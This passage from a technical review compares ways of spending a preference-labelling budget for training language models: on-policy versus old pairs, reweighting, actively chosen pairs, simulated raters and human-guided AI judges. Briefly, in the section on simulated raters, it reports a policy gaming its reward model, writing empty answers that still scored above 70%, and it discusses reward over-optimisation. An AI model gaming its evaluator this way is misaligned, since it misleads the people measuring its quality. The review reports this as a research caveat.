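On-policy pairs were better for Llama-3 in both rounds. Zephyr gained more from old pairs at first, but after one round of old pairs, on-policy pairs added 12.5 points, while more old pairs added only 3.0. Phi-2, the weakest of the three, always did better with old pairs.

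Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the policy is weak and rarely produces good outputs, so it learns little from comparisons among its own outputs and needs diverse examples from elsewhere. Once it can produce good outputs, it enters the second stage, preference fine-tuning, in which the quality of the outputs matters more than their diversity.

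To check that being on-policy was not the only factor, they also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3, which were better than the UltraFeedback outputs but less diverse. These pairs added 5.4 points to the untrained Zephyr, far less than the 12.7 from UltraFeedback. After Zephyr had trained for one round on UltraFeedback, the Llama-3 pairs added 8.6 points, while UltraFeedback added only 3.0. Zephyr's own outputs still did best at that point, so their advantage probably does not come from quality alone.

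The team also proposes a test for telling the stages apart. For each prompt, the evaluator compares the policy's two outputs with the two old ones, and the laboratory trains on whichever source wins more often. The policy's outputs won 62% of the time for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, and the test correctly predicted the better source for each model in the first round. It failed once in the main experiments, when Zephyr's outputs won 58% of the time after an on-policy round but training on the old pairs then helped more.

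Human raters can run the test, since a few hundred comparisons are enough to distinguish a 40% win rate from a 60% one. The result applies only to the policy, old outputs and evaluator tested. A laboratory whose policy already produces better outputs than most of its old data will probably gain little from training on that data again. Llama-3 gained only 0.1 points from its second round of training on old pairs.

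Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, attribute most of the differences between datasets to the quality of the preferred output. If preferred outputs follow a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones an independent distribution $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

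When $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected outputs come from the starting policy, every term except $\pi_w$ cancels. The trained policy then reproduces the preferred outputs and can't be better than they are.

Their experiments on UltraFeedback prompts support the same conclusion. When the rejected output was the worst available, improving the preferred output from low quality to the best available raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the preferred output was the best available, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% regardless of the rejected output's quality. In another test, improving the preferred outputs while keeping the quality gap within pairs about the same added 7 to 9 points. Widening the gap while keeping the same preferred outputs added about one point.

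On-policy outputs helped mainly when the rest of the data was good. Replacing a tenth of the pairs with on-policy ones raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred outputs were of high quality, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Replacing a fifth brought no further gain. Keeping the preferred outputs fixed and sampling only the rejected ones from the changing policy gave a win rate of 37.6%, close to the 35.8% from ordinary supervised training on the preferred outputs. New samples may therefore add little if they are used only as rejected outputs.

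Tang and colleagues' finding that a strong policy's outputs made poor offline training data seems to conflict with these results, but it came from pairs in which the strong policy produced both outputs. Pairs that combine an output the policy would produce now with a better one avoid this problem, which may be why mixed pairs did best in *AIR*. The better output can come from another model, or from the policy itself if the laboratory samples many candidates and keeps the best. Keeping the best requires an evaluator that can identify it, so on-policy sampling becomes more valuable as the evaluator improves.

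### Reweighting old labels

A laboratory can also leave the outputs alone and change how much each old label counts. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model during training and give each old comparison the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{now}}(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{now}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that produced the pair. If one output has become three times as likely and the other half as likely, the pair counts 1.5 times. With unlimited data, the reward model would then fit the raters' preferences as well as it can on the current policy's outputs. The policy trains against the new reward model, with the KL penalty now measured from its latest version, and the cycle repeats.

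In summarisation tests with a gold evaluator, three such cycles raised a one-billion-parameter policy's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. A 6.9-billion-parameter policy went from 64.9% to 79.8%. On a chatbot task the gains were about three points. The method took 19% longer to run and needed no new labels. Later cycles helped less, and in a single longer run the win rate was 71.7% after three cycles, 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five.

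Much of the improvement seems to come from moving the KL penalty. In a single-run comparison, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%, PPO with the moving penalty and the original reward model reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came without reweighting. The remaining four points are not much larger than the usual variation between runs.

The weights also have to be flattened heavily, because a few large ones would otherwise dominate. If 1% of 10,000 pairs have a weight of 50 and the rest have a weight of 0.5, the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, gives only about 390 pairs. Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. Powers up to 0.03 also beat PPO, with no clear trend, so it is unclear how much correction took place. The method also requires the probabilities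 that the original policy assigned to its outputs, which a laboratory often won't have for data from other models.

In the same experiments, online methods did better than DPO when labels were plentiful but worse when they were scarce, perhaps because the reward model was then too inaccurate to guide the policy. This suggests that the gain from online training in general depends on already having enough labels, even if it requires no new ones.

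### The missing fresh comparisons

Online sampling and reweighting can't show what raters would think of a kind of answer they have never judged. In Tang and colleagues' online runs, the preference model became less accurate on the policy's outputs as training went on, and no run included new labels that might have corrected it. An experiment with fixed labels therefore can't measure the value of a new comparison. That value could be large, since in Kim and colleagues' theory each round of new labels makes the next round more informative. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) also favours collecting comparisons closer to the policy's outputs, but gives no rule for how many to buy.

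The right baseline for measuring the value of new human labels is online training on the old labels, which the fixed-label experiments provide. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, online sampling beat offline training by 30 points on AlpacaEval with no new human labels. A study that compared online sampling plus new labels with offline training on old labels would wrongly attribute that whole gain to the new labels.

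## Simulated experiments that buy labels on the current model's outputs

To measure the value of fresh comparisons, researchers have to repeat a whole training run several times, using the same number of labels but allocating them differently each time. At $1.40 for a seven-minute human comparison, a single run with 200,000 labels would cost $280,000. The experiments therefore use a simulated rater, usually a large reward model, which can label any output at very little cost.

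### The same labels on four schedules

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, made the most direct comparison. Their policy was a Gemma model with nine billion parameters that had already had supervised training. Their simulated rater was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored the two outputs, converted the difference into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and used that probability to draw its choice at random. Its choice was therefore nearly random when the scores were close, but it almost always chose the higher-scoring output when they were far apart. The team wanted a rater much larger than the policy because human preferences may be more complex than the policy's own reward model can represent.

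There were 200,000 training prompts, with one comparison per prompt, in batches of 64. The team tried four ways of collecting the labels.

| Regime | Source of the outputs that the rater compares | When the models learn from the labels | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Once, after the last label | Random |
| Periodic | The policy from the latest refresh | Every 400 batches (25,600 labels), starting again from scratch on all labels so far | Random |
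| Online | The latest policy | After every batch of 64 labels | Random |
| Information-directed | The latest policy | After every batch of 64 labels | The pair on which the reward model is most uncertain |

Here, "offline" describes only the labels. The policy still trains on its own new samples, scored by a reward model fitted to the old labels, so this regime is the right baseline for measuring the value of new labels.

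For the final test, each trained policy answered 1,000 new prompts. Its win rate was the average probability that the simulated rater would prefer its answer to the starting policy's. The information-directed regime needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate the offline regime reached with 200,000.

The periodic regime first refreshes after 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 labels it is still identical to the offline regime. A lab that bought 20,000 labels in one batch would likewise not yet have gained anything from fresh comparisons.

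### How the online algorithm works

Each cycle of the online regime has four steps:

1. The policy writes 16 outputs for each of 64 prompts, and the rater compares two of the 16, picked at random.
2. The reward model learns from the 64 choices.
3. The updated reward model scores all 16 outputs for each prompt. The policy trains on the pair that the rater judged and on the pair with the highest and lowest scores.
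4. The policy writes 16 outputs for each of another 64 prompts. Without consulting the rater, it trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs and on the second-highest and second-lowest.

The policy therefore trains on 256 pairs for every 64 labels. The team also tried training the policy directly on the rater's choices, without a reward model, but the results were not competitive.

When the policy trains on a pair of outputs $y$ and $y'$, the strength and direction of the push on $y$ is

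$$p(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

where $p$ is the reward model's probability that $y$ is better and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Each pair appears in both orders. If $p$ is 0.8 and $\epsilon$ is zero, the better output gets a push of +0.3 and the worse one gets −0.3. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the pushes are +0.35 and −0.25. A KL penalty also keeps the policy close to a running average of its own recent versions.

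Without the small addition, the win rate rose for a while and then collapsed. Slowing down the learning or going back to an earlier version of the policy limited the damage but gave worse results. Tang and colleagues observed that training on pairs tends to make both outputs less likely, and the addition may work by countering this tendency. A laboratory whose online run collapses should check the learning algorithm before concluding that fresh labels don't help.

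The information-directed regime changes only how the algorithm picks the pair for the rater. The reward model gets 100 additional sets of small output networks, which increase its size by well under 5%. These start from different random weights and learn from the same choices, so their predictions converge where the labels provide enough evidence and continue to differ elsewhere. For each of the 120 possible pairs of the 16 outputs, the algorithm calculates the variance of the 100 predicted probabilities. It then sends the rater the pair with the highest variance.

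This differs from picking the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict. If all 100 networks give a probability of 0.5, the outcome is a coin toss, but the variance is zero and the label would give the reward model very little information. If half predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, the variance is 0.16, and a single label is evidence for one half's prediction over the other's. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about water-rich foods is positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

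### Tenfold measured, a thousandfold projected

Asghari and colleagues also project that with a million labels their algorithm would match offline training on a billion, a gain of 1,000 times. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the win rate $w$ after $n$ labels with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $b$ sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink and $a$ is the number of labels at which the curve gives a win rate of 50%. They fitted one curve to the information-directed regime and another to the offline regime, then extended both. The offline curve has to hold for 5,000 times as many labels as anyone collected.

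The projected gain is very sensitive to the ratio of the two values of $b$. A tenfold gain at 20,000 labels grows to a thousandfold gain at a million only if $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed regime as for the offline one. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The tenfold gain is an experimental result, but the projected thousandfold gain is too uncertain to use in a budget.

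Even a tenfold gain, if it carried over to human raters, would be worth more than replacing raters who are 70% reliable with perfect ones. Under the effective-comparisons formula, that replacement is equivalent to collecting 6.25 times as many labels.

Human raters could probably keep up with this algorithm if they worked continuously, comparing outputs that the policy had just produced. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 means 313 updates, far too many to pay the set-up costs of a separate collection round for each. Twenty raters who each took seven minutes per comparison would finish a batch in about 22 minutes and all 20,000 labels in 117 hours, or about three working weeks. The laboratory would have to keep both the raters and the training hardware available throughout.

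### How much comes from choosing the pairs

The tenfold gain is for the full algorithm, and the paper doesn't divide it between fresh labels and informative pairs. Its plots show all three alternatives well ahead of the offline regime, with the information-directed one doing best. The difference between the online and information-directed regimes is a fairly clean measure of the effect of choosing informative pairs, since the team found that the larger output network alone did not help the other regimes. The difference between the offline and online regimes is a less clean measure of the effect of fresh labels, because the online regime also has the small addition $\epsilon$ and trains on the best and worst of 16 outputs.

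Theory gives a reason to expect some gain from choosing pairs. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, show that the information in one comparison is

$$p\,(1-p)\; g\,g^{\top}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the rater prefers a given output and $g$ is the difference between the two outputs' score gradients. The gradient describes how an output's score responds to small changes in the reward model's parameters. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.09 for a pair that the rater would decide 90–10, so the even pair can carry 2.8 times as much information. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) builds a selection rule on the same idea, that near-ties are the most informative pairs to label. But $g$ also has to be large. "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." are nearly tied, and comparing them is useless because almost any change to the reward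 model would move both scores together.

Feng and colleagues change how the policy generates pairs instead of selecting from a pool. For half the pairs, both outputs come from the current policy. For the rest, one output comes from a version of the policy that exaggerates what training has changed so far, and the other from a version that partly undoes it. Generating the pairs takes 1.5 times as much compute as ordinary sampling. In the second round of DPO training on an eight-billion-parameter model, their method matched the final reward of ordinary sampling with about 40% fewer labels, and ended at a KL divergence of 25 instead of 35.

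*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) reports a much larger saving on a simpler problem, recovering the hidden scores of 100 simulated items from noisy comparisons. Its best method pairs items whose results so far make the outcome uncertain, much as a chess tournament does. This method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing needed more than 17,500 to do better. However, the simulation includes no language model. A reward model has to score outputs that no rater has seen, and repeatedly comparing the same 100 items would help little with that.

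Experiments with language models have given mixed results. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) sampled eight outputs per prompt from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and used DPO's implied scores to predict the margin between the outputs in each pair. Policies trained on the pairs with the smallest predicted margin were better than those trained on random pairs, and policies trained on the pairs with the largest margin were worse. Over three rounds of 5,000 labels each, policies trained on small-margin pairs kept improving, while those trained on random pairs improved a little and then got worse.

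Lee and colleagues (*Random Is Hard to Beat*, 2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection. They trained models of up to seven billion parameters with online DPO, using several reward models and AI judges as raters. When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, random pairs gave higher win rates than actively selected pairs for all three policies: 85.5% against 78.5%, 85.1% against 66.4%, and 68.5% against 65.1%. With a strong open reward model as the rater, there was little difference.

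The two studies may not conflict. Oh and colleagues first selected the prompts on which the policy's outputs varied most, then the pairs with the largest margin between implied scores. Yang and colleagues had found that large-margin pairs were worse than random ones. Oh and colleagues tested only this one rule, so their result counts against it but doesn't rule out better ones.

They also object that active selection made each training cycle take 20 times as long, 181 seconds instead of nine. That is a serious drawback when an AI judge supplies the labels, but it hardly matters with human raters. At an assumed $4 an hour for the GPU, a 181-second cycle costs about 20 cents and covers a whole batch of comparisons, while a single human comparison costs 67 cents.

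Active selection did make some runs more stable. With the two weaker reward models as raters, one of the policies lost about 10 to 12 points of accuracy on general benchmarks under random selection, averaged over three runs, because some runs collapsed. Under active selection, the same policy lost almost no accuracy.

The most informative pair of answers may be the wrong one to show to customers. When a laboratory collects choices from people using its product, both answers should be good. The algorithm in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) picks the second output to make the comparison with the first as uncertain as possible when the raters are paid, but picks another output that is likely to be among the best when the system is in use.

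### Fresh labels also improve the reward model

In the experiments by Singhal and colleagues, the policy writes pairs of outputs, the reward model labels them, and the policy trains on them with DPO. At intervals, the gold evaluator labels a few of these pairs, and both the reward model and the policy learn from the new labels. On the task of using as many target words as possible, the gold evaluator labelled two pairs for every 32 that the reward model labelled.

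That task shows how much fresh labels can matter. Online training against a reward model fit to 50,000 gold labels, all for the initial policy's outputs, reached an average of 7.8 target words. A policy trained directly on 5,600 gold labels, 4,000 of them for new outputs, reached 16.2. Using the new labels to update the reward model as well raised the result further.

The gain from updating the reward model differed by task:

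- On two tasks, collecting target words and writing text that a large model finds much more probable than a small one does, the policy reached a higher final reward.
- When the goal was to use many different nouns, the policy reached about the same maximum sooner. The paper reports a score of 35 after 100 new labels, against 300 for direct training. It attributes this result to the target-word task, but that task's maximum is 30, so the figures probably belong to the noun task.
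- In arithmetic, where each problem had exactly one correct sequence of steps, there was no clear gain.
- In a realistic chat setting with only 500 labels from GPT-4, which cost $60 per run, the policy improved faster on GPT-4's own ratings. On AlpacaEval there was no consistent pattern.

A policy can't make up for a shortage of fresh labels by training on the same ones more times. When the policy trained directly on the 4,000 new labels in the target-word task, four passes over each batch gave the score of 16.2, but 16 passes reduced it to 2.1. An updated reward model can instead label 16 different pairs for every gold label, so the policy gets the same amount of training on more varied data.

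The reward model also needs new labels to stay accurate. Singhal and colleagues measured how well a reward model trained on 50,000 old labels ranked the policy's latest outputs. Its accuracy generally fell as training went on, at some points to nearly 50%, which is chance level. The reward model that kept receiving new labels stayed above chance and sometimes improved, although it had seen far fewer labels in total. In a chat setting with a stronger reward model as the gold evaluator, the advantage was smaller and appeared mainly early in training.

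Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, found a similar benefit with a single round of labels. They had GPT score about 1,700 outputs from a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. Training the policy directly on these scores improved it by less than 0.1 points. Using the same scores to train an evaluator, which then labelled about nine times as many pairs, gave the policy a larger but still small improvement of more than one point on both AlpacaEval and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

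On-policy outputs were also better training data for the evaluator than the human-written answers the team already had. Nearly all of those answers were good, so GPT gave most of them high scores, and from 3,000 scored answers the team could get only 200 training examples with a balanced range of scores. The policy's own outputs varied more in quality, so the team could use all of them. Choosing a varied set of prompts or outputs for GPT to score added another 0.3 to 0.4 points on one version of MMLU, but gave no clear benefit on AlpacaEval.

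The policy's gain on AlpacaEval was 1.42 points with 1,200 scored outputs but only 0.86 with 4,800, even though the evaluator's accuracy kept rising. The results varied by 0.5 to 0.8 points between runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

Spending on fresh comparisons therefore overlaps with spending on better evaluation, because fresh comparisons also make the reward model more accurate on the outputs it will have to score next. If a laboratory's reward model improves after a round of fresh labels, that isn't a reason to move money from labels to evaluation. Fresh comparisons don't make the raters more accurate, though, and raters' mistakes go into the reward model however new the outputs are.

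### How to divide labels among rounds

Most laboratories collect human labels in a few large batches, so they need to know how many batches to collect and how large each should be. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds with a small policy of 410 million parameters. In each round, a gold evaluator with seven billion parameters labelled pairs of the latest policy's outputs for 1,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a new reward model and optimised the policy against it with PPO, using a very weak KL penalty to make over-optimisation easy to see.

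The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold evaluator's narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third. Every method the team tried still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth round. The slowdown roughly matches Gao and colleagues' logarithmic formula, which predicts that the third round brings 59% of the second round's gain and the fourth round 42% of it.

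Part of the improvement came from having more labels in total. But the team also trained reward models on only the latest 1,000 pairs, as many as the first reward model had. In the first round, the policy's true quality fell steeply once its KL divergence passed about 200. It held up much better with a fourth-round reward model trained only on the latest pairs. Those pairs included the kind of outputs that earlier reward models had overrated, so the new labels could correct the errors.

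Training each reward model on all the labels collected so far clearly beat training it on the latest batch alone. When the team kept the training set at its original size, a sample of labels from all rounds did slightly better than the latest batch. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did no better than using the latest one, at least when the models were small.

Restarting each round of policy training from the original supervised policy was the most reliable choice. When the team continued from the latest policy instead, a policy that had over-optimised in an early round usually did not recover, even with a better reward model. Asghari and colleagues' online algorithm never resets the policy, but it updates the reward model after every 64 labels, so the policy has little time to exploit any one version. A laboratory that collects labels in large batches should probably reset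 the policy before each round.

Yang and colleagues tested how to divide a budget among three rounds. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4 and by the reward model that supplied the labels.

| Prompts in rounds one, two and three | Win rate, labelling reward model | Win rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 19.06 | 12.05 |
| 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 19.57 | 13.11 |
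| 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 19.41 | 13.49 |

The team recommends spending more in early rounds, because a better early policy produces better outputs for the later rounds to compare. The evidence for this is weak, because the two judges rank equal and shrinking rounds in different orders and AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, which leaves a sampling error of about one point. Both judges rank growing rounds last, which is consistent with Kim and colleagues' theory that the first batch should be large. Under that theory the final batch should also be large, but none of the three schedules combined the two.

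### What a simulated rater leaves out

A simulated rater is as reliable on the last label as on the first. Asghari and colleagues' rater chooses almost at random on close pairs, but the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for this kind of noise, and the rater's preferences stay the same throughout. Human raters, by contrast, may make more mistakes as the outputs improve. If their reliability fell from 75% to 65%, as in the earlier example, a tenfold gain from fresh labels would shrink to less than fourfold.

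Careful pair selection is especially exposed to this problem, because an algorithm that looks for uncertain pairs could easily send raters the ones they are worst at labeling. In Feng and colleagues' formula, an even pair carries 2.8 times as much information as a 90–10 pair, provided that the labels follow the reference judge's probabilities. If raters make no additional errors on the 90–10 pair but flip 20% of their labels on the even one, the information in the even pair is multiplied by $(1-0.4)^2 = 0.36$. It drops from 0.25 to 0.09, the same as for the 90–10 pair.

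These experiments also assume that every label costs the same, though Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real pairs differ in difficulty. Two answers that disagree about a fact take longer to judge than two that differ in wording, because the rater may have to look the fact up. A method that needs 40% fewer labels saves money only if the pairs it selects take less than 1.67 times as long to judge. If they take twice as long, it costs 20% more.

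The simulated rater that labels the training pairs usually also scores the trained policy, as in the experiments by Asghari and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues. A policy can learn to exploit the rater's quirks, which can inflate its score even on new prompts. In an extreme case recorded by Oh and colleagues, a two-billion-parameter policy wrote shorter and shorter answers during training, and by step 500 all 16 of its sampled answers were empty. Its win rate was above 70% according to the reward model that had labelled its training data.

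Nothing suggests that Asghari and colleagues' policies failed in this way. In one example from the paper, the information-directed policy solves a word problem that the offline policy gets wrong. But using a shared judge probably gives an advantage to the regimes with fresh labels, because those labels train the reward model on the rater's responses to the policy's newest outputs, including any that the rater wrongly prefers. A test with an independent judge would show how much of the gain is real.

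None of these studies varied the rater's reliability alongside the collection schedule, so they measure the benefit of fresh comparisons at only one level of evaluator quality. Repeating Asghari and colleagues' four regimes with 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels flipped, and with a separate judge for the final test, would allow a direct comparison of the two ways to spend the budget. This experiment would need no human raters, but it could miss errors that human raters share, because random flips do not push the policy in any particular direction.

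## Experiments that stretch human labels with AI judges

An AI judge costs about a cent per comparison, so it can label around a hundred pairs for the price of one human comparison. A laboratory can therefore use its human labels to support the judge. People can supply examples for the judge to follow, label the pairs it would probably get wrong, or check a sample of its labels so that the laboratory can correct for its bias. The judge then labels everything else. How much the human labels help depends on how well the judge does without them.

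### The same money spent on people or on an AI judge

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic preference pairs at equal cost. They trained three open models of seven to eight billion parameters to give helpful answers and to summarise Reddit posts. They took the human pairs from existing datasets and assumed a cost of $1.30 each. For the synthetic pairs, an eight-billion-parameter model wrote both the user's messages and the two answers, and a 32-billion-parameter judge picked the better answer. Synthetic pairs cost one to two cents each, so $1,000 bought about 98,000 conversations or 52,000 pairs of summaries, compared with 769 human pairs.

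Each policy first learned to imitate the preferred outputs and then trained on the pairs with DPO. A different AI judge compared the policy's answers on 2,048 test prompts with reference answers.

Most of the benefit from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, and for summaries within the first $100. After that, win rates levelled off or fell. At $1,000, one policy's win rate on helpfulness dropped from 87.6% to 79.4%, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Since one small model wrote all the outputs and one judge labelled them, extra pairs probably added little new information. A stronger generator and judge might well allow larger gains.

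Human data improved the policies much more slowly. Up to $1,000 of HelpSteer3, the best human dataset for helpfulness, hardly changed them. At $13,000, which bought 10,000 pairs, it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. The Llama policy reached a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% with synthetic data. The Qwen policy started at 41%, fell to 20% after training on 230 human pairs, and needed about 6,000 pairs to return to 41%.

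The datasets behind these results differ in their outputs as well as their labels. The human-labelled summaries date from OpenAI's work in 2020, while a much newer model wrote the synthetic ones. Because every policy was first trained to imitate the preferred outputs, better outputs would have helped even if the labels had been equally good. Having people and an AI judge label the same pairs would separate the two effects.

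The assumed price of a human comparison also matters. Banerjee and colleagues checked prices from $1.00 to $1.60 and found the same pattern, but published estimates go as low as 10 cents. At that price, the 10,000 human pairs would cost $1,000, as much as the largest synthetic dataset. At $2.33, the price calculated earlier for a long answer, they would cost $23,300.

Mixing human and machine-labelled pairs nearly always did worse than using the better of the two sources alone. The team split $13,000, spending 95% to 99% of it on human data. Machine-labelled pairs are so cheap that 1% of the budget buys about 1.3 of them for every human helpfulness pair bought with the other 99%. On summaries, the Llama policy's win rate was 52% to 56% with mixed data and 59% with human data alone, even though the mixtures contained at least 95% as many human pairs. Simply adding machine-labelled pairs to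 human ones can evidently do harm.

### How the AI marker could tilt the comparison

An AI judge also scored the final policies, which could favour either source. Language models probably share some preferences that people don't, so another model may rate a policy trained on one model's preferences more highly than people would. The helpfulness test's format also suited the synthetic conversations, because the team had modelled them on the dataset that supplied the test. HelpSteer3's conversations were about six times as long.

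The marker's instructions for summaries put brevity and format ahead of coverage. This is reasonable for summaries, but it gave synthetic data an advantage, because policies trained on it wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, against 213 for those trained on human data. On helpfulness, length may have favoured HelpSteer3 instead, since AI judges tend to prefer long answers. Policies trained on HelpSteer3 wrote answers averaging 288 tokens, against 82 for those trained on synthetic data.

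The AI judge probably favours synthetic data, especially on summaries. This bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap at low budgets, where the human data barely improved the policies, but it could easily change which source wins at $13,000. To check the judge, two of the authors labelled 50 comparisons per task, and it agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other. They did not ask people to rank the finished policies, which would have been a more direct test.

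### Using human labels to guide the judge

Liu and colleagues used human labels to direct AI judges, working from 40 million public preference pairs whose labels varied in quality. The first stage of their process ran for eight rounds with these steps:

1. People check the labels on a small set of pairs, following strict written rules.
2. The team trains a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tests it on the human-checked ones.
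3. For each human-checked pair, a search finds similar pairs that nobody has checked. It returns eight if the reward model got the pair wrong, and four at most if it got the pair right.
4. Several AI judges label the new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in their instructions as examples. Each judge votes more than once, and the team combines the votes.

The second stage needs no people. The team trains another reward model on only the human-checked labels, and keeps a pair in the dataset if its existing label agrees with this model and with either the first-stage reward model or the AI judges. This process produced 26 million curated pairs. People had checked fewer than 500,000 of them, and probably closer to 100,000, judging by the team's weekly output.

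The table shows what human guidance added in the first stage, measured by the average benchmark score of reward models trained on an early version of the data.

| Data so far | No curation | AI judges without human guidance | Human-guided curation | Human-guided, with rejected labels reversed and kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| After round 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
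| After round 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| After round 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

In the second stage, adding 12 million pairs without curation gained almost nothing, while curated data brought the largest gains. A reward model trained on 290,000 curated pairs, a 1.8% sample of an early 16-million-pair version of the dataset, beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter reward model. Reversing rejected labels added four points with human guidance and almost nothing without it. Reversal works only if the rejected labels are wrong. In a later check, people agreed with 92% of the reversals made by the full process, but with only 60% of those made by two older reward models.

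Human guidance also made the AI judges' labels more accurate. Without it, they matched the human-checked reference labels on 75% of objective pairs, such as those decided by a fact, and on 63% of subjective pairs. With human guidance and retrieved examples, agreement rose to 93% and 84%. If the remaining errors were independent, the value of each AI label would rise from 0.25 to 0.74 effective comparisons on objective pairs and from 0.07 to 0.46 on subjective ones. An AI judge's errors are often systematic, so these values are probably too high. The people who made the reference labels had also used AI tools, which favours any method that combines human and AI judgment.

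The care people took mattered more than their involvement alone. In one experiment, the same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. Adding guidelines written for each pair raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full rules, with search engines and AI assistants, raised it to 3.2. A laboratory that plans to have an AI judge label millions of pairs based on a few human labels therefore has a strong reason to make those labels as reliable as possible, since the judge will copy their mistakes too.

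Better reward models also trained better policies. Training a Llama model against the team's new 8-billion-parameter reward model raised its average on four chat benchmarks from 33.2 to 40.9, while their older 27-billion-parameter one raised it only to 34.4. AI judges mark these benchmarks, so the caution about Banerjee and colleagues' marker also applies here.

The need for human guidance may be shrinking. The team also combined all its AI judges, including some of the strongest models available in 2025, into a single panel. The panel averaged 86.0 on seven benchmarks, slightly above the 85.7 of the eight-billion-parameter reward model trained on the curated data, but it would have been too expensive at the time to run on millions of pairs. With the stronger models of late 2026, AI judges working without human guidance might score well above the 74.2 in the table.

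Liu and colleagues suggest splitting a $50,000 budget evenly between 50,000 human labels at 50 cents each and 500,000 AI labels at five cents each. They would then filter several million more pairs at a cent each, which would put the plan tens of thousands of dollars over budget.

### Deciding which pairs need a person

If people can label only some of the pairs, the laboratory has to choose which. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes HyPER, a method for making this choice developed at the research institute Ai2. The team first collected both human and GPT-4 labels for more than 10,000 pairs. From these they built many datasets, each using human labels for a different selection of pairs and GPT-4 labels for the rest, and trained a reward model on each. They then fitted a simple regression to predict the reward model's benchmark score from the kinds of pairs that had human labels,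 such as those with long prompts or two very similar answers.

For a new dataset, the method generates many ways to split the pairs between people and GPT-4 and picks the one with the highest predicted score, without training more reward models. On the original dataset, sending about 37% of pairs to people gave a better reward model than sending them all. Miranda reports similar patterns on three other datasets.

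Human labels helped most on pairs with moderately complex prompts or moderate safety concerns. This may be because GPT-4 could already handle the simple pairs, while the hardest ones were as difficult for people as for GPT-4. Always sending the hardest pairs to people could therefore waste money.

Mixing failed in Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, where they added synthetic pairs with different prompts and outputs. HyPER instead keeps the pairs fixed and chooses who labels each one. Replacing a person's label with the judge's helps when the judge is more accurate on that pair.

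HyPER saves money only after a large initial expense. Training its predictor required buying human labels for every pair, including those the method would later give to GPT-4. At 67 cents each, 10,000 human labels cost $6,700. Using people for 37% of a later dataset of the same size would save about $4,200, ignoring the small cost of AI labels, so the initial collection would pay for itself after two such datasets. The predictor would also have to remain accurate on the later data. Another weakness is that it predicts RewardBench scores, which have been a poor guide to how well a reward model trains a policy.

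### Correcting a biased judge

A small human sample can also correct an estimate based on the judge's labels, without identifying which labels are wrong. Suppose a laboratory wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two answers. An AI judge labels 10,000 pairs and picks the longer answer 70% of the time. On another 100 pairs of the same kind, people pick the longer answer 58 times and the judge picks it 69 times. The judge therefore seems to pick the longer answer 11 percentage points more often than people do, and subtracting this from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 59%.

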